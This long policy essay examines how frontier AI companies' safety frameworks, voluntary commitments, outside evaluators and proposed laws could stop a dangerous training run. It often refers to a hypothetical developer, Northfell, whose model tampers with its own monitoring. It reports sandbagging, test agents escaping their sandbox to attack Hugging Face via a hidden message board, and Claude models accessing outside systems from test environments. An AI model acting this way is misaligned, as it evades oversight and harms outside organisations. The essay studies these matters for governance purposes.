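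OpenAI also lists "research categories", which are risks it studies but has set no thresholds for. One of them is "sandbagging", when a model deliberately does badly on a test. The lack of a threshold for sandbagging is a problem because a model that hid its abilities could pass the tests that the rest of the framework depends on.

### How the promises to pause have changed

Anthropic's 2023 policy promised that the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its scaling outpaced its safety procedures. The policy allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe, and said the company would consult governments before using it.

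The second version, in October 2024, explained what a pause would involve. If Anthropic couldn't yet provide the ASL-3 security that one of its models needed, it would monitor any newer model during pre-training and, if that model turned out to be as capable, "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to a danger that already existed.

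Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) separated what the company would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry. TIME reported that Anthropic now promised to delay development only if its leaders thought both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Kaplan told the magazine that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors carried on. The new version also moved the ASLs, once the centre of the policy, to an appendix of notes.

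Competitors' behaviour thus went from being a reason to suspend the promise in an emergency to being a condition of the promise itself. Kaplan's argument is reasonable, and a company that admits it would carry on in those circumstances is more honest than one that promises to stop and doesn't mean it.

But a promise that applies only to a clear leader does little to constrain companies in a close race. A constraint would be most useful then, because a leader has the strongest reason to cut its precautions when a rival is just behind, as the model by Armstrong and colleagues shows. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it is ahead.

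The policy has changed quickly since then. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July, which makes five versions in less than five months. The July version still has the appendix on competitors. Anthropic keeps its earlier versions online and marks the changes, so outsiders can at least track them.

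OpenAI's promise has changed less, and its 2025 version is the firmest promise to stop training in any of the three frameworks. The 2023 version allowed a model to be "developed further" only if its risk after safeguards was High or lower, so OpenAI had to stop developing any model that remained Critical. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

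Even so, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from the time, notes that the company had not yet worked out its responses to Critical thresholds. The halt was therefore a placeholder that OpenAI could end by writing a standard and deciding it had met it, and outsiders could not know how demanding the standard would be. The August announcement about Astra made this a practical question, and OpenAI delayed the model while it strengthened the safeguards.

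Google DeepMind gave itself more flexibility from the start. Its 2024 framework said that if a model got close to a dangerous level before the safeguards were ready, the company would "put on hold further deployment or development" or take other steps, such as designing more precise tests. The 2025 versions rely more on a review before release, in which the company has to make a case that the safeguards are good enough.

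California's SB 53 now makes it a little harder to weaken a framework quietly, because a large developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But under SB 53, a precise promise to stop training carries a legal risk that a vague one doesn't, so a cautious lawyer at Northfell would probably recommend vague wording.

### Who has the last word

Under all three frameworks, the people who decide whether a model is safe enough work for the company that built it. The frameworks differ more in who can overrule those people.

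Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a position the policy has required since 2023, decide together. A board of directors oversees them. Anthropic is a for-profit public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are outsiders who may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board.

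Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public added detail about the founders' power. Fortune reports that the seven co-founders hold, through a company they own, a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except that board majority. They lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though Anthropic can amend the arrangement.

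The trustees can't order a training run to stop. If they thought Anthropic was making a serious mistake, they would have to elect directors willing to overrule or replace the chief executive. That might be possible during a 100-day run, but it would be a slow way to deal with a model that was already tampering with its monitoring. The founders' vote isn't an independent check on the chief executive either, since Amodei is one of the founders.

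Public shareholders will have almost no say. This protects Anthropic from investors who want it to move faster, but it also prevents investors worried about safety from forcing it to slow down.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of employees judges whether safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations, but management makes the decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Under the 2025 framework, a board safety committee can review and reverse that decision.

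OpenAI began as a non-profit. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation that runs the business. The foundation appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. To get the restructuring approved, OpenAI made promises to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. On safety and security questions, directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's safety committee can demand further safeguards, including a halt to a model's release.

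These formal powers look stronger than Anthropic's arrangement, at least for releases. But OpenAI is also the best-known example of how formal power may not be enough. In November 2023, the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, which it had the legal right to do. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him then left the board. The dispute wasn't about a particular training run, and a board with clear evidence of danger might get more support from staff. Still, a board that wants to halt a valuable run needs employees and investors to accept the decision.

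Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, where Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes. It has neither a trust nor a controlling non-profit. Its internal councils can delay a model, but they answer to the executives responsible for Google's profits.

### Promises made together

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test models with help from outside experts before release, protect unreleased weights from theft, and share information about risks. They also promised to report publicly on what their models could do and to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than the best then available.

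None of the companies' commitments included circumstances in which they would stop training. O'Brien and Miller reported that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

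The next joint promise went much further. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included the main American developers, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds.

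The companies jointly promised to stop dangerous training, but each chose its own thresholds and decided whether it had reached them, so one that set them very high might never have to stop. The commitments did lead some companies to write down a stopping rule for the first time. Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, included a promise to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk that the company couldn't reduce.

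President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, so the agreement isn't limited to systems that surpass humans. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made both earlier promises, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company.

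The Accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. It calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to establish four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models don't break into computer systems.
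2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

Recent incidents prompted the warning about breaking into computer systems. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents that occurred during testing.

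The four layers would make it more likely that the problem with Northfell's tampering model reached the board. Monitoring would detect the tampering, the internal team and the auditor would check the monitoring, and the committee would ask what managers were doing about it. Training could continue throughout, because the Accord calls for companies to fix problems but doesn't name a capability or level of risk at which they must stop. In this respect, it is weaker than the Seoul commitments, although more specific about who should check what.

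It also has no penalties, as Gan pointed out, and creates no new regulatory requirements. Neither Mascellino nor Basu reports a deadline for putting the layers in place, whereas the Seoul signatories had nine months to publish their frameworks. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so some details may come later. Meetings about standards are less likely to cause antitrust problems than an agreement to slow down.

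The fourth layer would work very differently across companies. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so an independent committee there would oversee a chief executive who can replace its members. OpenAI already has a safety committee, so the Accord may change very little there.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. The signatories and the White House disagreed about how much the Accord had settled. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, according to Basu, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

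### Outside checks and embedded evaluators

Companies also let some outsiders test their models, including, in the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with its predecessor in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI reached agreements with the centre in May 2026, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). Officials described the partnerships as renegotiated Biden-era agreements.

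The agreements allow the centre to evaluate models before and after release and to do related research (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Three months later, the government met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House. The meeting produced the unpublished voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

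A test before release can delay a launch, but it usually comes too late to affect the training run. Outside testers also see only what the company shows them. If they can examine a finished model but not its training records, they may miss that it behaved strangely months earlier.

Outsiders can also check a company's reasoning about risk. In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on the danger that its models might sabotage its work, and gave the evaluation organisation METR access to an unredacted version to critique. Since version 3.0, Anthropic's policy has included procedures for outside review of its risk reports, covering how it selects reviewers, when they get access and what they must assess. Reviewers can find weak arguments, but they depend on the company to include the important facts in the report.

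Embedded evaluators are meant to reduce that dependence by having employee-like access. They could follow a run in progress, talk to the engineers and notice problems that nobody had written up. Anthropic committed to admitting them in September 2026 without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei reported in November that it had begun working with such evaluators. He also wants a law requiring other companies to admit them.

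OpenAI is the only competitor known to have promised the same thing. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have endorsed outside auditors or evaluators by signing the Accord. Amodei describes this as a similar step, but a company could presumably satisfy the third layer with an auditor who visits once a year and might arrive long after a dangerous run had finished.

How much an embedded evaluator can achieve depends on the terms of the agreement:

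- Access: whether it covers unfinished models, internal messages and meetings at which managers discuss risk.
- Publication: whether the evaluator can report a serious problem without the company's approval.
- Money: whether the company pays the evaluator directly, which could make criticism expensive.
- Dismissal: whether the company can end the arrangement as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

There are good reasons to restrict some of evaluators' access. Evaluators who can see everything can leak trade secrets or details that help someone steal the model's weights, so a company will want to vet them. The longer they work alongside its staff, the more they may come to share the company's view of what is normal.

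If Northfell had admitted an embedded evaluator, that person could have learned about the tampering on the same Monday as the safety staff. The evaluator could have reported it to the board, but would have had no power to stop the run. Going to the authorities might also have been risky, because SB 53's whistleblower protections are for a developer's employees and may not cover someone who works for another organisation.

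## Whether voluntary promises hold

Northfell could promise in its framework to stop a dangerous training run. Sceptics doubt that such promises survive a race, and their argument goes like this:

1. Keeping a safety promise costs a company more as competition gets fiercer.
2. The company can amend the promise whenever it likes.
3. No outsider can make the company keep it.
4. Companies are most tempted to cut precautions in a close race, when the danger is also greatest.
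5. Therefore the promise binds least when it matters most.

Suppose Northfell would have to delay its new model by three months to keep its promise. If its nearest rival is a year behind, the delay costs $200 million in lost sales. If the rival is about to launch a similar model, the delay costs $900 million. Openly breaking the promise would cost $400 million, because some customers and staff would leave. On these invented figures, Northfell keeps its promise in the first case and breaks it in the second. But it could also rewrite the promise, explain why, and lose perhaps $100 million in goodwill, which is less than the delay would cost in either case.

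### Promises that changed under pressure

Anthropic's promise to pause is the best-documented example. The company made it in 2023 and dropped it in February 2026, blaming "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to the press, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member preferred the new, more flexible policy to being tied "to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will be tempted later. Sceptics think a safety promise should restrain a company in roughly the same way.

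The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. The institute organised the 2023 pause letter, so it is hardly neutral, but the changes appear in the companies' own documents. Companies have withdrawn other kinds of promises too. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* recounts that Google said in 2018 it would not build AI for weapons, then withdrew this promise in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics.

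Promises that cost companies less have lasted better. Anthropic's first policy also committed it to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer and updating the policy regularly, and GovAI notes that later versions kept these procedural commitments. Google DeepMind has even added risks to its framework. The first premise predicts this pattern, since naming an officer costs almost nothing and a pause could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

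The second premise is true. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in under three years. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives a more worrying example, comparing two versions of xAI's framework. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency. By August, it had dropped the first commitment and weakened the second to "we may notify". xAI also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds from the final version. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities.

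xAI might have decided that the thresholds were badly chosen. It gave no reasons, though, so outsiders can't tell whether it had learned something or was avoiding an inconvenient rule. Anthropic explained its own rewrite at length. Even so, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments. Strictly speaking, the policy had always allowed amendments. People who relied on the promise to pause, perhaps when they decided to work at Anthropic, may not find that much comfort.

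### Scoring companies against their promises

Counting kept promises is difficult because outsiders can see a company's documents much more easily than its conduct. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the signatories of the 2023 commitments. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded companies on the promises they made in Seoul. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the risk-management non-profit SaferAI, scored companies' safety frameworks, while the Future of Life Institute grades companies' safety practices more broadly.

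| Study | Evidence | Companies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Companies' own public documents, to the end of 2024 | 16 | Average 53%; OpenAI highest (83%), Apple lowest (13%) |
| The Midas Project | Follow-through on the Seoul commitments, February 2025 | 16 | Ten fell short; the best grade was B−, and six got an F |
| Stelling and colleagues | The text of safety frameworks | 12 | Median 18%; Anthropic highest (34%), Cohere lowest (8%) |
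| Future of Life Institute | Public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a company survey, to 3 June 2026 | 9 | Anthropic highest (C+); xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F |

Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

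The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the average was about 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds.) A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because it may have excellent security but withhold the details to avoid helping thieves, and it had never promised to publish them.

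The method can also inflate scores. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they made no models that produce either. All 16 got a point for reporting what their models can do, which most companies would do anyway to attract customers. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The scores therefore can't show how much the promises changed companies' behaviour. None of the White House commitments was a promise to stop training, so the scores also can't show whether companies would keep that kind of promise, which is the hardest to keep.

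The Seoul commitments did include such a promise, but trackers have mostly had to check an easier one, which was that each company would write and publish its own framework by February 2025. Four more companies joined the original 16, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 still had no published framework. Stelling and colleagues name only six, which is still 30% of the signatories.

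The low scores in Stelling and colleagues' study partly reflect a demanding standard. Its 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied its peers' best provision for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could promise a lot more than they do.

This study scores only the wording of each framework, so "we will" earns more credit than "we may", whether or not the company means it. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. A small company that is unlikely to build a dangerous model can also make bold promises at little risk. G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, received the third-highest score, and SaferAI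 had helped write its framework.

The Future of Life Institute's index comes closest to measuring conduct, because its seven outside reviewers also consider safety incidents, benchmark results and press investigations. The reviewers choose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute admits it has to assume official company reports are truthful, and only five of the nine companies answered its survey.

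OpenAI ranked highest for risk assessment in the July edition because it ran a wide range of tests and worked with outside testers. That grade was based on evidence up to 3 June, just before OpenAI had one of the worst safety failures in the industry's history.

### Tests from 2026

In July, OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the AI platform. The agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

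The Hugging Face incident was a failure of safeguards, which is different from a broken promise, but it exposed a gap in promises that apply mainly to releases. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that drove the attack as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, so a promise to test models thoroughly before launch would not have covered it. The Future of Life Institute's July index had recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before, rather than after, using a model widely inside the company.

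OpenAI let outsiders investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at its offices. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their analysis was 91 pages long, more than twice the length of OpenAI's own account. OpenAI could redact the analysis, but METR found that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

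OpenAI was more open than any law required, but only after the damage was done and on its own terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that developers who give assessors access to private information can strongly influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the assessors publish. METR has since called for companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

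In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports very different accounts from the two sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

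Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. A company must be able to stop employees from leaking secrets, including secrets that would help someone steal a model. But even if the dismissals were justified, they could weaken OpenAI's safety promises. Outside evaluators need employees to speak frankly to them, and an employee who doesn't know exactly what the three were dismissed for may say as little as possible. The researchers' letter warned of this and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors.

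Other events from 2026 count against the sceptics. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public in April after the model found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, sometimes for less than $50 a run. OpenAI delayed Astra over its possible cyber capabilities and twice paused training after its agents escaped. Both companies were competing hard at the time, and a delay to a leading model is expensive. (OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 is weaker evidence, since the government had asked for it.)

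Astra is the best of these examples, because OpenAI acted on a threshold it had published more than a year earlier. It was also under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, so a careless launch could have done unusual damage to its reputation. In terms of the Northfell example, OpenAI had more to lose by breaking the promise as well as by keeping it. The sceptics' conclusion is therefore too strong, since companies do sometimes keep expensive promises in a close race, at least when the delay is temporary and people are watching. But no frontier developer is publicly known to have abandoned a training run for good because its own rules required it.

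### Chemicals and nuclear power

Older industries have also tried to govern themselves after frightening accidents. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that all its members had to adopt. At first, no outsiders checked whether companies followed the codes.

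Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the toxic emissions that American factories had to report to the government. They compared members with other chemical companies over about a decade, adjusting for differences in size and in what the factories made. Members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join to improve their reputation and then do little. The association later required members to get independent certification.

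The nuclear industry's effort went better. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. Its teams, which include experts from other companies' plants, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO shows the grades to the industry's assembled chief executives, which embarrasses badly run companies in front of their peers. The grades also affect what operators pay for insurance.

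INPO's scathing criticism of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had slept on duty, helped force out the utility's top executives in 1988. Across the industry, emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to around one a year by the mid-1990s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also became stricter after Three Mile Island. The commission had already closed Peach Bottom before the executives left.

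| Condition | Chemical companies, 1990s | US nuclear operators | AI companies, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert inspectors with inside access | Not required | Yes | Just beginning |
| A cost for doing badly | Expulsion, in theory | Peer pressure and dearer insurance | Mostly bad publicity |
| A regulator able to stop operations | In some cases | Yes | Not clearly, for training in the US |
| Little direct competition | No | Yes | No |
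| One company's accident threatens all | Partly | Yes | Partly |

Competition may be the hardest of these differences to remove. In INPO's early years, most American utilities were regional monopolies that could pass safety costs on to their customers, so a plant manager in Ohio lost nothing by telling one in Georgia how to prevent an accident. But if Northfell shares a better way to control its models, a rival may use it to take Northfell's customers.

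AI companies have some sense of shared fate. Amodei wrote in September that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. But an embarrassing failure at OpenAI might simply send its customers to Anthropic, whereas a second meltdown could have closed nuclear plants across the country.

Inspection is easier to copy. Brundage and colleagues, who want outside audits of whole companies, describe four levels of assurance. The best current practice in AI reaches only the first, where auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to do that. INPO's example also suggests a trade-off over secrecy. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, which encourages staff to be honest. The public can accept this secrecy more easily when a regulator with the power to close plants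 can see the reports.

### What voluntary promises can still do

Defenders of voluntary promises see them as a step toward law. Wildeford points out that early airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations, and that those practices later became the basis of federal rules. Companies can test a practice before a legislature requires it, which lowers the risk of an unworkable or harmful law. California, New York and the EU have already turned safety frameworks from a voluntary practice into a legal duty.

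The process can also work against safety, because if lawmakers mainly copy what companies already do, a company that weakens its promises makes a weaker law more likely. Some frontier developers had promised to pause under certain conditions before SB 53 passed, but the law doesn't require their frameworks to include such a promise. Aviation also had decades to turn habits into rules. Wildeford himself doubts there will be as much time with AI, and notes that an industry can't learn from an accident that nobody survives.

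A promise may also matter in court. Judges and juries decide whether a company was negligent by asking whether it took reasonable care, and what similar companies do is part of the evidence. If most frontier developers test for biological risks before release and Northfell doesn't, an injured person could cite that as evidence of negligence. But an industry can't fully protect itself by promising little. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not having working radios, even though few tugboats carried them.

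The sceptics' third premise, that no outsider can enforce a promise, is less true than it was in 2023. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has brought cases over false claims about AI, as BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) points out. Those cases involved exaggerated claims about products, but a company that advertised its safety rules while ignoring them might face a similar one. California can also now penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

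This makes it riskier to break a promise secretly, the kind of violation that customers and journalists find hardest to punish. It does much less to stop a company from openly weakening its promises. If Northfell's framework required it to halt its run, it could publish a weaker version the same day, cite competition, and probably continue training without breaking California law.

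## Supervision, licensing and liability

Northfell could avoid its own stopping rule because it both wrote the rule and decided whether to follow it. Several proposals would still let companies train large models but would take away one or both of those powers. Some would let an outsider forbid a training run, while others would only allow outside inspection or make the company pay for harm after it occurs.

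| Proposal | Who can say no | When | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A government agency | At any time | Confidential records, interviews and tests inside the company |
| Compulsory audits | Nobody directly, though a law could forbid release without a clean audit | At intervals, and after big changes | Non-public information |
| Compulsory embedded evaluators | Nobody directly, but they can alert an agency | At any time | Whatever an employee could see |
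| Training licence | A regulator | Before a run starts | Tests of earlier models, plus safety and security plans |
| Release licence | A regulator | Before release | Tests of the finished model |
| Waiting period | The law itself | Before a new model helps build the next | A finding that the model is much more capable |
| Liability | A court, by awarding damages | Normally after the harm | Proof of harm and its cause, and often of carelessness |
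| Private verifiers | A state-licensed body, by refusing a certificate | Usually before release | The verifier's own tests |
| Resilience | Nobody | Never | None needed |

### Examiners, auditors and evaluators

Government examiners work at the largest American banks year-round. They read internal records, question managers and give each bank a confidential rating. They can also tell a bank to fix a weakness before the bank has broken any law. A bank that refuses can face formal orders and restrictions on its business. Under the bank-examiner model, officials would supervise frontier developers in much the same way. They wouldn't need a complete definition of a safe model in advance, because they could respond to what they found.

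Koonin sees merit in the continuous contact and confidentiality of a version of this idea from the Wall Street Journal. But banks can't easily escape their supervisors, because they need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company that found supervision intolerable could relocate, spread its work over several countries or publish its models.

This overstates how easily a frontier developer could move abroad. It would have to find tens of thousands of chips and a new power supply there, persuade its researchers to emigrate, and still sell to American customers. Publishing its old models wouldn't free its next training run from supervision either. Koonin's argument is stronger for developers already abroad, because an American examiner has no authority over them.

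Banking also shows that examiners can see a problem and still fail to stop it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. If an examiner at Northfell noticed the tampering on Monday and gave managers 90 days to write a plan, most of a 100-day training run would be over before the plan was due. A supervision law would need to specify which findings require an immediate halt.

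An audit is more limited. An outside firm checks the company's claims against evidence and reports its conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want audits for developers whose models are no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would interview staff and have access to the inner workings of models, training processes and records of how the company divides its computing power. They would also examine models the company uses only internally.

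An audit proves less the more the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. At AAL-2, auditors get more non-public information, examine the whole company and rely less on its own statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible.

A law could therefore require AAL-2 fairly soon, but an AAL-2 auditor might well miss a training run that a company was determined to hide. Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, so an audit of Northfell's monitoring would expire if the company replaced the software.

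Compulsory embedded evaluators would have the same kind of access as those some companies now accept voluntarily, but the law could prevent Northfell from choosing its own evaluator or dismissing one it disliked. It could also let the evaluator report the tampering directly to an official with the power to halt the run. Without such an official, making evaluators compulsory would mostly make more people aware of the danger.

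### Permission before training or release

Under a licensing law, a developer must wait for a regulator's approval before going ahead. If the regulator only has the power to block, the developer can go ahead until the regulator intervenes. The difference matters most when the regulator is short of staff, because delays in its reviews hold up developers only under a licensing law.

American rules for drug trials combine the two. A company can normally start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the Food and Drug Administration puts the trial on hold. A similar rule for AI would require Northfell to file its plans a month before a large training run, and the company could then go ahead unless the regulator objected.

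In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* used aviation regulation as its model. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would require outside tests of any model above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. If the results were bad enough, the government could block or reverse the model's release. By November, Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block training.

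VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also want laboratories to prove their safeguards before they cross shared capability limits. That would put the burden of proof on the developer, as licensing does.

A training licence is harder to judge than a release licence because the regulator can't test the finished model. A law might therefore grant permission in stages. For decades, American nuclear operators needed one permit to build a reactor and another licence to run it. Northfell might likewise need approval to start training and again at set points during the run, when inspectors could test the unfinished model and possibly catch the tampering. Ten days of waiting with idle chips would cost Northfell about $28 million at each stage.

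### Pacing by law

A regulator could license every model and still let the whole field move too fast for safety work to keep up. "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 open letter from AI company employees, raised this problem, warning that automated AI research could speed up progress until people can't understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing AI progress.

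The letter asks for tools to carry out a slowdown but doesn't ask for a slowdown yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as meant for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The letter doesn't specify what they would be, who would control them or what evidence would justify using them.

The letter's vagueness helped it attract senior signatories. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them, and quotes an estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed within a day. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter was still "softpedaling" the danger of extinction.

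Amodei's November essay is much more specific. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the five principles Amodei wants in legislation:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined process that prevents "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".
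3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor without human involvement.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Only the second and fifth proposals would let anyone stop a training run. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the fifth as a set of capability thresholds. A company couldn't train or deploy a model beyond the next threshold until its safety and security had improved enough. Much would depend on what counts as enough, because there is no agreed measure of safety to compare with the measures of capability.

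Under the fourth principle, a company that trained a model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Using AI to improve AI is already a practical problem, since METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

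Suppose Northfell needs 180 days to develop its next model with help from its old one, but only 90 with help from the model it has just finished.

| Date | Without a wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The new model is finished and starts work on its successor | The new model is finished, but only the old one may work on the successor |
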